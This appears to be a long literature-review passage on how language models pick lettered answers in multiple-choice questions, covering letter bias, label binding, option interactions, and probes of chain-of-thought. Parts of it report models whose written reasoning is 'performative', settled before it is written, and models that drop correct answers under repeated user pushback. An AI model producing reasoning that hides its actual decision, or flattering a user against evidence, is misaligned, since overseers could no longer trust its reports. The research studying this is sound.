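The small GPT-2 models have a much stronger preference. In *Anchored Answers*, Li and Gao (2024) tested four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on five sets of questions with two to five options. They used only questions whose right answer wasn't A. Depending on the set, GPT-2 Large still answered A on 97.6% to 100% of them, and GPT-2 Small on 32.1% to 63.0%.

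The models can do two of these tasks when they don't have to give a letter. In one, they complete a sentence with the right person's name, and in the other, they give a year later than the one in the text. They therefore have the ability these tasks require, even though they fail the lettered versions. They also favoured A when the options were random characters or words, so the preference doesn't depend on evaluating the options.

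To find its source, Li and Gao divided each MLP layer's output into fixed vectors, which the layer adds together in amounts that depend on the prompt:

```
MLP output = Σ_n c_n · v_n
```

The value vectors v_n are learned in training, and c_n is the amount of each one that is added. The researchers multiplied the vectors by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens they promote. In GPT-2 Large, vector 1541 in layer 34 strongly promotes "A" and similar tokens, and it contributed to the bias on all five sets. The other GPT-2 sizes have comparable vectors in their later layers. In GPT-2 Medium, one of them promotes "first" and "1", so the preference may also involve the first position in the list.

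Some attention heads contribute too. In GPT-2 Small, heads L8 H1 and L10 H8 attend more to the label A than to the right label. The researchers swapped the attention weights on these two labels in single heads of the larger models. In one GPT-2 Medium head, the swap gave the right answer on about 92% of the name questions, but on only 2% to 24% of the questions in the other sets. It rarely helped in GPT-2 XL.

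Editing the value vectors worked far better. For several vectors, accuracy rose to between 90% and 100% on every set. But the formula for the edit includes the direction of the right letter:

```
new v = v − W_U[A] + 8 · W_U[right letter]
```

As written, the edit gives the model the answer. The effect also depends on how much of the right letter the researchers add. With one vector in GPT-2 Small, accuracy on the name questions fell from 44.6% to 1.2% as they reduced the factor from 8 to 5. Those questions have only two options and the right one is always B, so any edit that replaces A with B would appear to work perfectly. The results show that a single value vector can control which letter GPT-2 outputs, but not that the model had found the right option before the bias interfered.

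A similar problem affects their finding that the last one or two MLP layers favour the right letter over A. Because A is never right in these tests, a layer that lowers A's score on every question would give the same result.

GPT-2 probably binds labels to options too weakly for a bias to disturb much. Robinson and colleagues found that the model's choice of content was almost random when the order of the options changed. This limits what Li and Gao's study, published in the Findings of the ACL in July 2025, can explain about newer models, which can bind labels but still favour certain letters. Li and Gao leave larger models to future research. In Olmo, MLP layers raise all four labels by similar amounts, and in Qwen an early preference for A mostly disappears before the output. Chinchilla has heads that attend mainly to one letter, so a preference in a larger model could also come from attention.

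### Labels that are harder to copy

If accuracy drops when only the labels change, the loss probably comes from label binding. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested this on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They gave seven models the same questions in 48 formats that differed in the labels and the punctuation around them, and rotated the options to cancel out any preference for certain positions.

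They also looked for heads that attend strongly to the labels and appear to copy them. For these heads, they computed an attention margin, the difference between the largest and second-largest attention weights on the labels. If B gets 0.80 and C gets 0.15, the margin is 0.65. They picked the heads on one dataset, V*Bench, and used the same heads on another, A-OKVQA. The table gives the average margin and accuracy for each set of labels.

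| Labels | V*Bench: margin | Accuracy | A-OKVQA: margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | 0.651 | 80.1% | 0.609 | 87.5% |
| A, B, C, D | 0.648 | 79.6% | 0.596 | 87.6% |
| Greek letter names | 0.620 | 76.7% | – | – |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.543 | 75.5% | 0.526 | 85.7% |
| I, II, III, IV | 0.499 | 74.3% | 0.509 | 86.2% |

Larger margins go with higher accuracy, with a correlation of 0.93 on both datasets. The images and the options' contents don't change, so worse evaluation of the options is unlikely to explain the lower accuracy. A weaker label lookup is more plausible, and it resembles what happened in Chinchilla, whose correct-letter heads barely attended to numbers. But each correlation is based on only four or five sets of labels, and the margin doesn't show whether the label with the most attention is the right one. Rosenthal and colleagues also didn't test whether changing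 the attention changes accuracy.

Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since Greek letter names are rare as labels but did better than numbers. In Olmo, unusual labels overtake A to D only near the end of the network, which suggests another reason some labels could do worse.

The tokenizer, the program that splits the prompt into tokens, causes a more basic failure. It can split "(A)" into "(A" and ")", which leaves a head that copies labels with no separate "A" token to copy. In formats where this happened, accuracy was on average 43 points lower for LLaVA-1.5, 31 for LLaVA-OV and 18 for Qwen2-VL. Accuracy didn't drop for Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL, so some models can recover the letter from the joined token. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the label separate, and the model's accuracy varied least across the formats.

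Rosenthal and colleagues had each model answer the questions in its own words, then included that answer in the multiple-choice prompt. This improved accuracy for most models, but the format of the labels still affected the results. Since the models then mainly had to match their answer to an option and give its label, at least part of the sensitivity to format must arise in those steps.

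## Whether the score of one option depends on the others

A letter bias can turn a right answer into a wrong one only after some part of the network has put the right option ahead of the others. On the score-and-compare account, this requires a comparison, but researchers use "comparison" to mean at least three different things.

With *independent scores*, the network scores each option as if it were the only one. Only the softmax combines the scores, turning them into probabilities. If green scores 2, red 1 and white 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Without white, green and red get 73% and 27%. Green is 2.7 times as likely as red in both cases. Choice theorists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

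With a *difference signal*, the network represents each option's score minus the highest score among the other options. For the same scores, the signal is +1 for green, −1 for red and −2 for white. If we replace white with an option that scores 3, green's signal drops to −1, although green fits the question as well as before.

In *relational evaluation*, the score of one option depends on the content of the others. The question "Which is the odd one out?" requires this. For apple, pear and bus, the scores might be 0, 0 and 3. If we replace pear with tram, apple becomes the odd one out, and the scores for apple, tram and bus become 3, 0 and 0. No fixed scores could produce both answers, because bus must score higher than apple in the first list and lower in the second.

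The mug question can be answered by scoring each option independently, so the model's letter can't show whether it did anything more. A better test is to change one option and check whether the odds between two others move. If they do, independent scores with a plain softmax can't explain the result. But the network might just have scaled up all its scores. If a longer list made it multiply every score by 1.5, green's odds over red would rise from 2.7 to 4.5 without any option affecting how another was evaluated.

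### Odds that move when the list changes

*Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study that put survey questions to language models, gives an example of how removing one option can change the odds between two others. Asked how important family is, a model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". Without the option "not at all important", which had received hardly any probability, the figures might be 75% and 15%. The odds between the two answers would fall from 12:1 to 5:1.

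Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, measured this on a large scale. They mainly tested Jev, a *decision model*, which takes a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The task was to pick the intent or topic of a short text. They started with the right option and the strongest wrong option, added a third, and averaged the results over different orders of the options to cancel out position effects.

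In Jev, the added option typically changed the odds between the other two by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, after correction for random variation between calls. Even a news topic that got at most 0.1% of the probability changed the odds. Kev-4B, which scores every option separately, showed almost no change, as expected. The largest shifts, by a factor of 2 to 3, occurred in a Qwen3.5-4B base model with all the options in its prompt, the system most like the models in the rest of this literature. However, the researchers measured the probability of each option's name, so label binding played no part.

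Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer as a third option shows more clearly what changes. If the options were scored independently, the paraphrase would take probability from both existing options, and the right one would fall from 65.6% to about 49%. In Jev it fell only to 64.0%. The paraphrase took its share almost entirely from the option it resembled, so the similarity between the two must have mattered. Greater decisiveness can't easily explain this. The Qwen model showed no such pattern on average. Its odds moved a lot on individual questions, but the shifts for and against the right option cancelled out.

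These shifts may affect probabilities more than choices. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, studied Laya, a small open decision model whose final layers let the options attend to each other. Adding options raised the odds of the right option against a fixed rival. The researchers also asked Laya about the right option and one rival at a time, then combined the answers to predict its results on the full list. The predicted accuracy was within 4.7 percentage points of the actual accuracy, but the predicted probabilities were off by 9 to 23 points. A researcher who only counts right answers could therefore easily mistake Laya for a model that scores each option independently. The texts were synthetic and Laya has its own architecture, so the exact figures may not apply to Llama or Qwen.

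### Answering without the question

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2 only the options from ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, so any success had to come from the options themselves. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the models beat a baseline that always picks the letter that is most often correct. The largest gain was 33 points on HellaSwag, where Llama answered 58.5% of the questions correctly without seeing the scene that the options continue. People wrote HellaSwag's right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed many of the answers.

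To check for memorised answers, Balepur and colleagues gave the models the question with four blank options, or with the right option printed four times. A model that had memorised the right letter could still give it, but the models hardly beat the baseline. The two remaining explanations are that a model finds some options likely in themselves, for instance because they contain the word "always", or that it uses relations between the options, such as one even number among three odd ones.

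The researchers separated these by showing the models one option at a time, without the question, and asking whether it was true or false. They converted the answers into a score comparable with accuracy on the full list:

```
no option judged true              → 0.25
right option judged false          → 0
right option and n − 1 others true → 1/n
```

On ARC and MMLU, the models did better with the whole list than with single options. Balepur and colleagues concluded that preferences for individual options can't fully explain the results and that the models probably use the options as a group. On HellaSwag, only Llama did better with the whole list, while Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single options.

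But the conversion loses information that a list of independent scores would keep. Suppose a model gives the four options a 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% chance of being true, and the first is right. All four count as true, so the model scores 0.25. A softmax over these numbers would still rank the right option first. The advantage of the full list could therefore come from ranking independent scores, without any relational evaluation. Judging options one at a time may also be harder. Rajput and colleagues found in Jev that yes-or-no questions about each option made the scores independent but lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, even with the text and the question available.

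Models can also use the options to guess the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example with the options Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it's the only drink. It could also notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. In both cases, the model's choice of the soda can depends on the other options.

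Balepur and colleagues asked the models to write a likely question from the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as choosing from the options alone, and there was moderate overlap in which questions the models got right with each method (average agreement was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). In a sample from ARC, Llama wrote an answerable question that led to the right option in 43 cases, and 42% of these questions meant the same as the original. This is good evidence that a model can combine the options to infer something that no single option contains, though it doesn't need to reconstruct the question when the prompt includes it.

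Newer models still do well when they see only the options and not the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) reports that all 12 models scored well above chance this way, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) used 400 legal questions that had passed a screening meant to exclude those answerable from the options alone. It reports that, without the question, GPT-5.6 scored 52.4% and DeepSeek R1 scored 23.1%, which is about chance.

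One case from the 2025 study shows how hard it is to prove that an option's score depends on the others. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini Pro chose the engine as the only item that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, it chose the bottle as the outlier. Fixed preferences, with the engine first and the bottle second, would give the same two answers. A list of engine, lorry, tractor and bottle would be a better test, because a model picking the outlier should prefer the bottle to the engine, which those fixed preferences rule out.

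### When the right option is missing

Another way to involve the whole list is to replace the right option with "None of the other answers". This option has no content to match against the question, and it's right only if every other option is wrong. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made this change to 13,346 MMLU questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value.

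| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% |

Each account can predict either result, although this one seems to fit score-and-compare better, since a model that takes the highest score would pick the best wrong option, while one that has retrieved an answer should detect that it is missing. With independent scores, a network could give "none of the others" a fixed score of, say, 1. It would then choose that option if the wrong options all scored 0.5, but not if one of them scored 1.5. A network that retrieves an answer could still pick the closest option, and would need an extra step to detect that nothing matches.

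The fixed score explains part of the data. GPT-3.5's 9% is far below guessing, so the model must avoid "none of the above" rather than fail to understand it. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that the phrase is common in training data but seldom the right answer. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions with this option. Accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when "none of the above" was the right answer, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a wrong one. A higher fixed score for the option would have both effects, though the training may also have taught the model to check the other options to some extent.

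Across 28 models, Tam and colleagues found that the drop was more than three times as large in business ethics as in mathematics. They think the models calculate an answer in mathematics and then find it missing from the options, while ethics questions require them to weigh the options against each other. However, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, so the calculation may have taken place in that text rather than within a single pass through the network.

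Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, kept only questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options, and then asked it about each option separately. On the MMLU questions, Llama 3 70B accepted the right option 97.2% of the time but rejected wrong ones only 41.7% of the time. Independent scores could produce this result if they rank the options well but have no reliable cut-off between right and wrong.

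Wang and colleagues also report that the model's confidence in the strongest wrong option was 84% to 99% of its confidence in the right one. They averaged only over wrong options that the model had accepted by mistake, so these figures overstate how close the two usually are.

High confidence in a wrong option is also compatible with independent scores. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found that models answering questions about videos stayed almost as confident after the right option was removed. If the right option has a probability of 90% and the others have 8%, 1% and 1%, removing the right option and rescaling the rest raises the 8% option to 80%.

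More recent systems can recognise a list with no correct option when the options are obviously unsuitable. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. When the other options came from unrelated examples, the models chose "none of the above" in 93% to 100% of lists. For legal cases with the original wrong options, they did so in only 7% to 37%. A fixed score for each option would produce the same pattern, since only the unrelated options would score low.

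If scores are independent, eliminating the lower-scoring options can't change which one wins. In *PoE*, Ma and Du (2023) had models score the options, masked those that seemed wrong and asked again. This helped on eight reasoning tasks, especially with logical reasoning. The gain suggests that the eliminated options had influenced the choice, but the second prompt is also worded differently. In a later version, *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions* (2025), the remaining options get new labels, so D becomes C when C is removed. Any change in the answer could then come from label binding.

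Asking a model for the wrong option is less informative. *It's Not Easy Being Wrong* (2023) found that models did this unreliably even with two options, where identifying the right one is enough to name the other. The models seem to have had difficulty with the instruction, and they would have this difficulty whether the network had scored both options or retrieved one answer.

### Which of these is largest?

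Some questions can only be answered by comparing the options. If the options are 40, 70 and 20 and the question asks for the largest, the model can't recall "70" beforehand, and, as in the rock-paper-scissors example, it can't tell whether the first option is right while reading it. But the model can still score each option independently, using the number's size as its score. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes small transformers that learned to do this. They attend exponentially more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to, so the comparison happens in the softmax.

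Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct does it differently. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) traced how it completes sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". When they copied activations from that prompt into "The maximum of 3 and 10 is", the model answered 3. The activations must therefore have carried the position of the larger number, which came first in the original prompt. If they had carried its value, the model would have answered 60.

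An attention head in layer 14 first copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. There, the residual stream holds both sizes along separate directions:

```
x = v_1 · f_1(first number) + v_2 · f_2(second number)
```

MLP neurons in layer 14 then compare the two sizes within limited ranges of values, and neurons in layer 15 combine these partial results into a signal for which is larger. When the researchers froze the 12 most important neurons, patching the sizes had much less effect on the answer.

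When a prompt contains three numbers, the model marks whether each number after the first is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 20, the mark is on at 70 and off at 20. An attention head at the end of the prompt then attends to the largest number. Hindupur and colleagues don't know how this head identifies it, but suggest that the model may select the last number whose mark is on. Patching the marks changed the model's preferences, so the marks contribute to them.

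This is a difference signal, because the mark on each number depends on how that number compares with the earlier ones, while its size is encoded separately. It also resembles the sequential variant of score-and-compare, except that the record is spread over the list. When a number's mark is off, the network mostly doesn't store at that number's position which earlier number is ahead.

The prompts had no lettered options, and the model answered with the number itself. The same mechanism might work with lettered options, since the model could use the position of the largest number to look up its letter, but no published study appears to have traced a "which of these is largest" question in that format. Numbers are also unusually easy to put in order. A model that can compare 70 with 40 using a dozen neurons might have no equivalent way to compare two historical explanations.

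### Experiments that could decide it

The simplest test is to duplicate an option and examine the model's outputs. Munot gave the three decision models lists of five copies of a right answer, which differed only in a random name, and rotated the copies through all positions. A model with no preference for a position would give each copy 20%. The gap between the highest and lowest copies averaged 17 to 26 percentage points in Jev, 37 to 77 in d1 and 51 to 79 in GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The last two models chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of cases.

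The sequential variant of score-and-compare would choose the first copy every time, because no later copy is better. A fixed bonus for the first place would do the same, and it might barely reduce accuracy on ordinary lists, where the right option usually leads by more than the bonus. (When there was only one right tool, d1's accuracy changed by at most 4 points between the first and tenth places.) Gradually improving the later copies would show how large an advantage they need, but only the internal scores would show whether an identical later copy scores lower than the first.

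Munot also removed the highest-ranked right option from lists with several right ones. If scores are independent, rescaling the old probabilities of the remaining options should predict the new probability of the next right option. For d1 on a tool-selection task, the prediction was 64% and the result was 61%. Across all models and datasets, the difference was between 1 and 13 percentage points. This is fairly close to what independence predicts, but large shifts in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, as they did in the Qwen model with the paraphrase.

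Researchers could distinguish all three kinds of comparison by using two interventions inside a network. In the first, they would raise the correctness mark on a losing option in small steps without changing the option's words. In the second, they would change the words while holding the mark fixed. They would measure the scores of the remaining options during both.

| How the options interact | Raise the mark on white | Change white's content, same mark |
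|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | Other scores stay the same | Other scores stay the same |
| Difference signal | Other scores fall once white is a close rival | Other scores stay the same |
| Relational evaluation | Other scores stay the same | Other scores can change |

Because of the causal mask, the changed option has to come early, and its effect has to be measured at a later option or at the final position.

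Researchers have done parts of this. Kamath and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both changed the winner by moving marks between options, but they didn't test how the other options' scores respond to a gradual change. Hindupur and colleagues changed the encoded size of one number and followed the effect on its comparison with another. This is close to the second intervention, but it used numbers in a sentence. No one seems to have combined these parts for lettered questions, although the probes that Wong and colleagues trained on Llama and Qwen could supply the internal scores.

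Blocking attention between the options would test for relations without requiring a known mark. Some decision models are built with such a block. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes a design called tree attention, in which each option can attend to the shared text but not to the other options. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a model that encodes the options separately and compares them only in a final component. In a model that normally lets options attend to each other, suddenly blocking that attention can do general damage, as probably happened when Ok and Lee cut the options off from the passage. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore sets out a test that blocks attention between the options in only four layers at a time, with controls that cut other connections in the same layers. In a model like Llama, even a clean result would apply only to the option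 tokens, because the final position could still attend to all the options and compare them.

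## Choosing a letter after written reasoning

Nearly all the circuit studies described so far made the model output a letter immediately after the prompt. Current models usually write out their reasoning first, in a text called a chain of thought, and give the letter at the end. For the mug question, the last lines before the final position might be:

```
The mug is green, and green is option A.
Answer:
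```

The written reasoning comes after the question and the options, so each of its tokens can attend to both. The model also runs through all its layers again for each token it writes. By the time it reaches the colon, the letter may already be in the text, and an attention head only has to copy it. If the text ends with "the mug is green", the model still has to look up that option's letter, as Chinchilla does. If it ends with "so it can't be red or white", the model still has to finish choosing an option.

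*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) compares small-scale training with and without written reasoning. Without written reasoning, the answer becomes readable to a probe only gradually, from the middle layers towards the output, but when the reasoning is in the context, a probe can read the answer at every depth. The slow formation of a letter in Olmo's last layers may therefore be typical only of immediate answers.

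### Copying the written conclusion

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) traced this last step in three small models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They used pairs of questions with the same two possible answers, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6. They ended both reasoning texts with the same phrase, then copied the vector at the stated answer from one run into the other, one layer at a time.

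In their main example, this patch moved the difference between the two answers' logits about halfway towards its value in the other run. Halfway is a tie if the two runs favour their answers equally strongly, so the patched token matters a great deal, but the rest of the context still counts. The patch stopped working in the later layers, at about the depth where patching the last tokens before the answer began to work. This suggests that heads in the middle layers carry the conclusion to the final position. The effect was larger when the conclusion and the final answer had the same format, as we'd expect if induction heads help to copy the conclusion.

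The answer written in the reasoning can also override evidence in the prompt. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) replaced the right answer in the reasoning of four Qwen3 models with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, while leaving the evidence in the prompt. This made 40% to 58% of their right answers wrong, compared with 5% to 11% for deleting a reasoning step. But the models gave the inserted title in only 28% to 39% of cases, so they weren't simply copying it.

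### How early a probe can read the letter

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They tried to predict the model's final letter at many points in its reasoning, using three methods. A probe predicted the letter from the activations up to that point. Forced answering made the model give a letter immediately. A second language model, the monitor, read the reasoning text so far and reported which answer the first model had settled on, if any.

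On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor could find a conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The table shows the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. A value near zero means they rose at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
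|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux answers from DeepSeek-R1, the probe predicted the final letter with at least 90% confidence at every step. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*, because the model continues to write as though the question were open. The term is slightly stronger than the measurement supports. The monitor was told not to work out the answer itself, so it was bound to score badly until the text stated a conclusion, and reasoning can be useful before then.

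Forced answering has a different weakness because the model may not have chosen a letter before the interruption. An interruption at the start of the reasoning makes the task an ordinary multiple-choice test, and the network can work out the answer between the interruption and the letter. If it gives the same letter after a page of reasoning, this shows only that both routes lead to the same answer, as they usually will on an easy question.

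The probe avoids this problem because it only reads existing activations. But it had to combine many tokens. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the letter isn't available at every position.

Among the DeepSeek models on MMLU-Redux, the probe's early accuracy also increased with model size. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it began near chance and rose steeply only in the second half of the reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, its probe was right 29% of the time, compared with 27% for always naming the most common letter. By the end, the probe was right 92% of the time. It used only 64 tokens at a time, so it may have missed an earlier signal.

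The same team used a probe that could use all the preceding text to predict which letter Qwen3-8B would choose on MMLU questions. Before the reasoning had mentioned any option's letter, the probe was already 40 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter. On questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe predicted the model's letter 80% of the time and the correct letter 12% of the time, so it wasn't just detecting which option was correct.

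### Before the first word of reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) placed their probes at the last token before the reasoning. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none of them specially trained to reason. Each task had two options, such as "plausible" and "implausible", labeled A and B in random order. The probes predicted the content of the option the model would choose, regardless of its letter.

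The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B. The last column is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case (0.5 for guessing).

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
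| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

A model's answer is hardest to predict in advance on tasks where written reasoning helps most. For the other four models, the AUC on logical deduction was only 0.69 to 0.78. Boppana and colleagues found the same contrast between easy and hard questions in much larger models.

The probe detects something closer to "implausible" than to "B", so the model still has to find the matching letter afterward. That order fits the retrieve-and-label account. But when the two options are opposites, a single number running from "no" to "yes" is both an answer and the difference between two scores, so these tasks can't distinguish between the accounts. A probe for four unrelated options would be more informative.

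### The next word or the final choice

While a model weighs the options in writing, its activations must also contain information about what it will write next, which a probe for the final answer might pick up by accident. Han and colleagues therefore trained separate probes for the next option the text would name and for the final answer, and applied both at the same tokens.

The first experiments used synthetic puzzles in which a model had to choose among several named candidates. Just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. The other identified the final answer 22% of the time, barely above the 19% expected by chance. Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result. The final-answer probe for Qwen3.5-4B was at chance sixteen tokens before the conclusion named the answer, but was right 86% of the time one token before. A researcher who tested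 only that last position might conclude that the model had already chosen its answer, when the probe may only have detected the word the model was about to write.

On MMLU with Qwen3-8B the order was reversed, and the final letter was much easier to read with a probe than the next letter mentioned. Han and colleagues can't say why, because the model, the task and the type of probe all changed at once. They tried to vary the model and the task separately, but this failed because some probes didn't train properly.

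*Why2Speak* (2026) points out a related problem with late probes. Once the model has written its reasons, a probe may read information that the network has copied back from the text.

### Removing, corrupting and overriding the text

To find out whether the early answer or the text determines the letter, Cox and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing the reasoning with misleading reasoning changed the answer more often, and on the anachronism questions it did so in more than half the cases for every model. So these models could usually give the same answer without any reasoning, but misleading reasoning could still change it.

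They also added the probe's direction to the activations while the model was writing. This changed answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions, and the reasoning often changed along with the answer. In one case, the text described Lionel Messi as a basketball player to justify the new answer. But the researchers kept adding the direction up to the letter, so it could have affected the letter directly rather than through the reasoning. They had little success with this method in a model trained to reason. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success using a similar method to change whether reasoning models called an external tool. They changed this decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark.

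To study cases where written reasoning clearly helps, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, excluded reasoning traces if the model could already answer correctly without them. They cut off each remaining trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. In GPT-OSS 20B, confidence usually jumped in one step, typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. They call this step the *commitment boundary*. Across four benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of the text, and GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%.

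Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on competition mathematics problems, which have no options. When they altered a fifth of the numbers before the boundary and removed the text after it, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they kept the whole text and altered a fifth of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95%. When they altered half the numbers instead, these figures fell to 27% and 72%.

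The earlier text evidently matters more, though the comparison somewhat favours that result, because the second condition leaves the decisive sentence intact and the model can copy from it. Corrupting the later text still changes 28% of the answers, so that text does have an effect, contrary to what the researchers suggest. It may add nothing when it agrees with the earlier conclusion but influence the answer when it disagrees.

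### Patching between runs with and without reasoning

Patching can test the role of the text without rewriting it. In Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), *Bypassing the Rationale*, the researchers took vectors from a run without reasoning and inserted them at the reasoning tokens of a run with it. They measured how much the log probability of the answer fell, and compared this with the fall after patching the same number of other tokens:

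```
index = max(0, reasoning drop − control drop)
        / (reasoning drop + control drop)
```

The full formula also sets the index to zero when both drops are tiny. On yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, the index averaged over layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.001 for Qwen3-8B and zero for Qwen3-4B. The researchers interpret low values as a possible sign that these models bypass their written reasoning.

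The index can also be low for other reasons. If patching the reasoning lowers the log probability by 2.0 and patching the control tokens lowers it by 2.5, the index is zero, although the reasoning clearly mattered. The researchers point out that patching a late layer comes too late if the network has already moved the information elsewhere.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, copied the vector at one reasoning token into the end of a prompt that asked for an immediate answer to a school mathematics problem. Without this patch, Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems. At least one patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, but the researchers tried every reasoning token at about half the layers, and most single patches failed.

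Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning succeeded 34% of the time and those from the last quarter 22%. The later patches should have worked better if the vectors contained a finished answer. Patches from verbs also worked better than patches from the numbers in the calculations. The model could keep writing after the patch, and patches from verbs and names often led it to write out a solution. Many of the successes therefore probably come from restarting the reasoning rather than transferring its result.

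Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran a smaller experiment in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 arithmetic problems. They copied attention heads' outputs from a run with reasoning into a run without it, exactly where the answer begins. Copying one head's output had no meaningful effect, but copying the outputs of a whole set of heads moved the model's output towards what it gives after reasoning. Outputs from a different problem had a similar but weaker effect, and random outputs did not. Since another problem's reasoning doesn't contain this problem's solution, part of what the heads carry must be more general, perhaps that a number should come next.

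None of these three experiments used lettered options. They show that information from reasoning can affect an answer, but they don't show whether that information reaches the final position as a letter, a place in the list or the content of an option.

### When the letter contradicts the reasoning

The letter a model chooses usually matches its written conclusion, but the last step is not always a copy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) reports that about 9% of a Llama model's multiple-choice outputs contained a valid calculation followed by the wrong option. Some of these errors came from converting units or decimals, so the model failed to match its result to the listed options.

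Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, got models to contradict their own reasoning by having a user repeatedly question their right answers. In one example, Qwen3-32B reached C in its reasoning but gave D as its answer. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the reasoning still reached the right option in about half the cases where the model first switched to a wrong answer. The samples were small, with 67 switches on one set and 40 on the other.

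To locate the error, they measured the probabilities of the letters right after the reasoning. The correct letter was the most probable in 84% of the contradictory cases, with an average probability of 82%. They conclude that something overrides the correct letter at the moment of output. But a model draws its letter from these probabilities, so it should seldom have given a wrong one. The context in the test probably differed from the one in which the model answered. The contradictions are real, but the measurement doesn't establish where they arise. The final position can attend to the user's messages as well as to the reasoning, and attention heads there may have copied the letter the user had suggested.

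### Comparing options in writing

In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times in its reasoning while answering a question about the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in B stayed above 90% throughout, so the written comparison didn't noticeably change the choice. The network may have retrieved B without comparing the options, or it may have scored and compared all four while reading the prompt.

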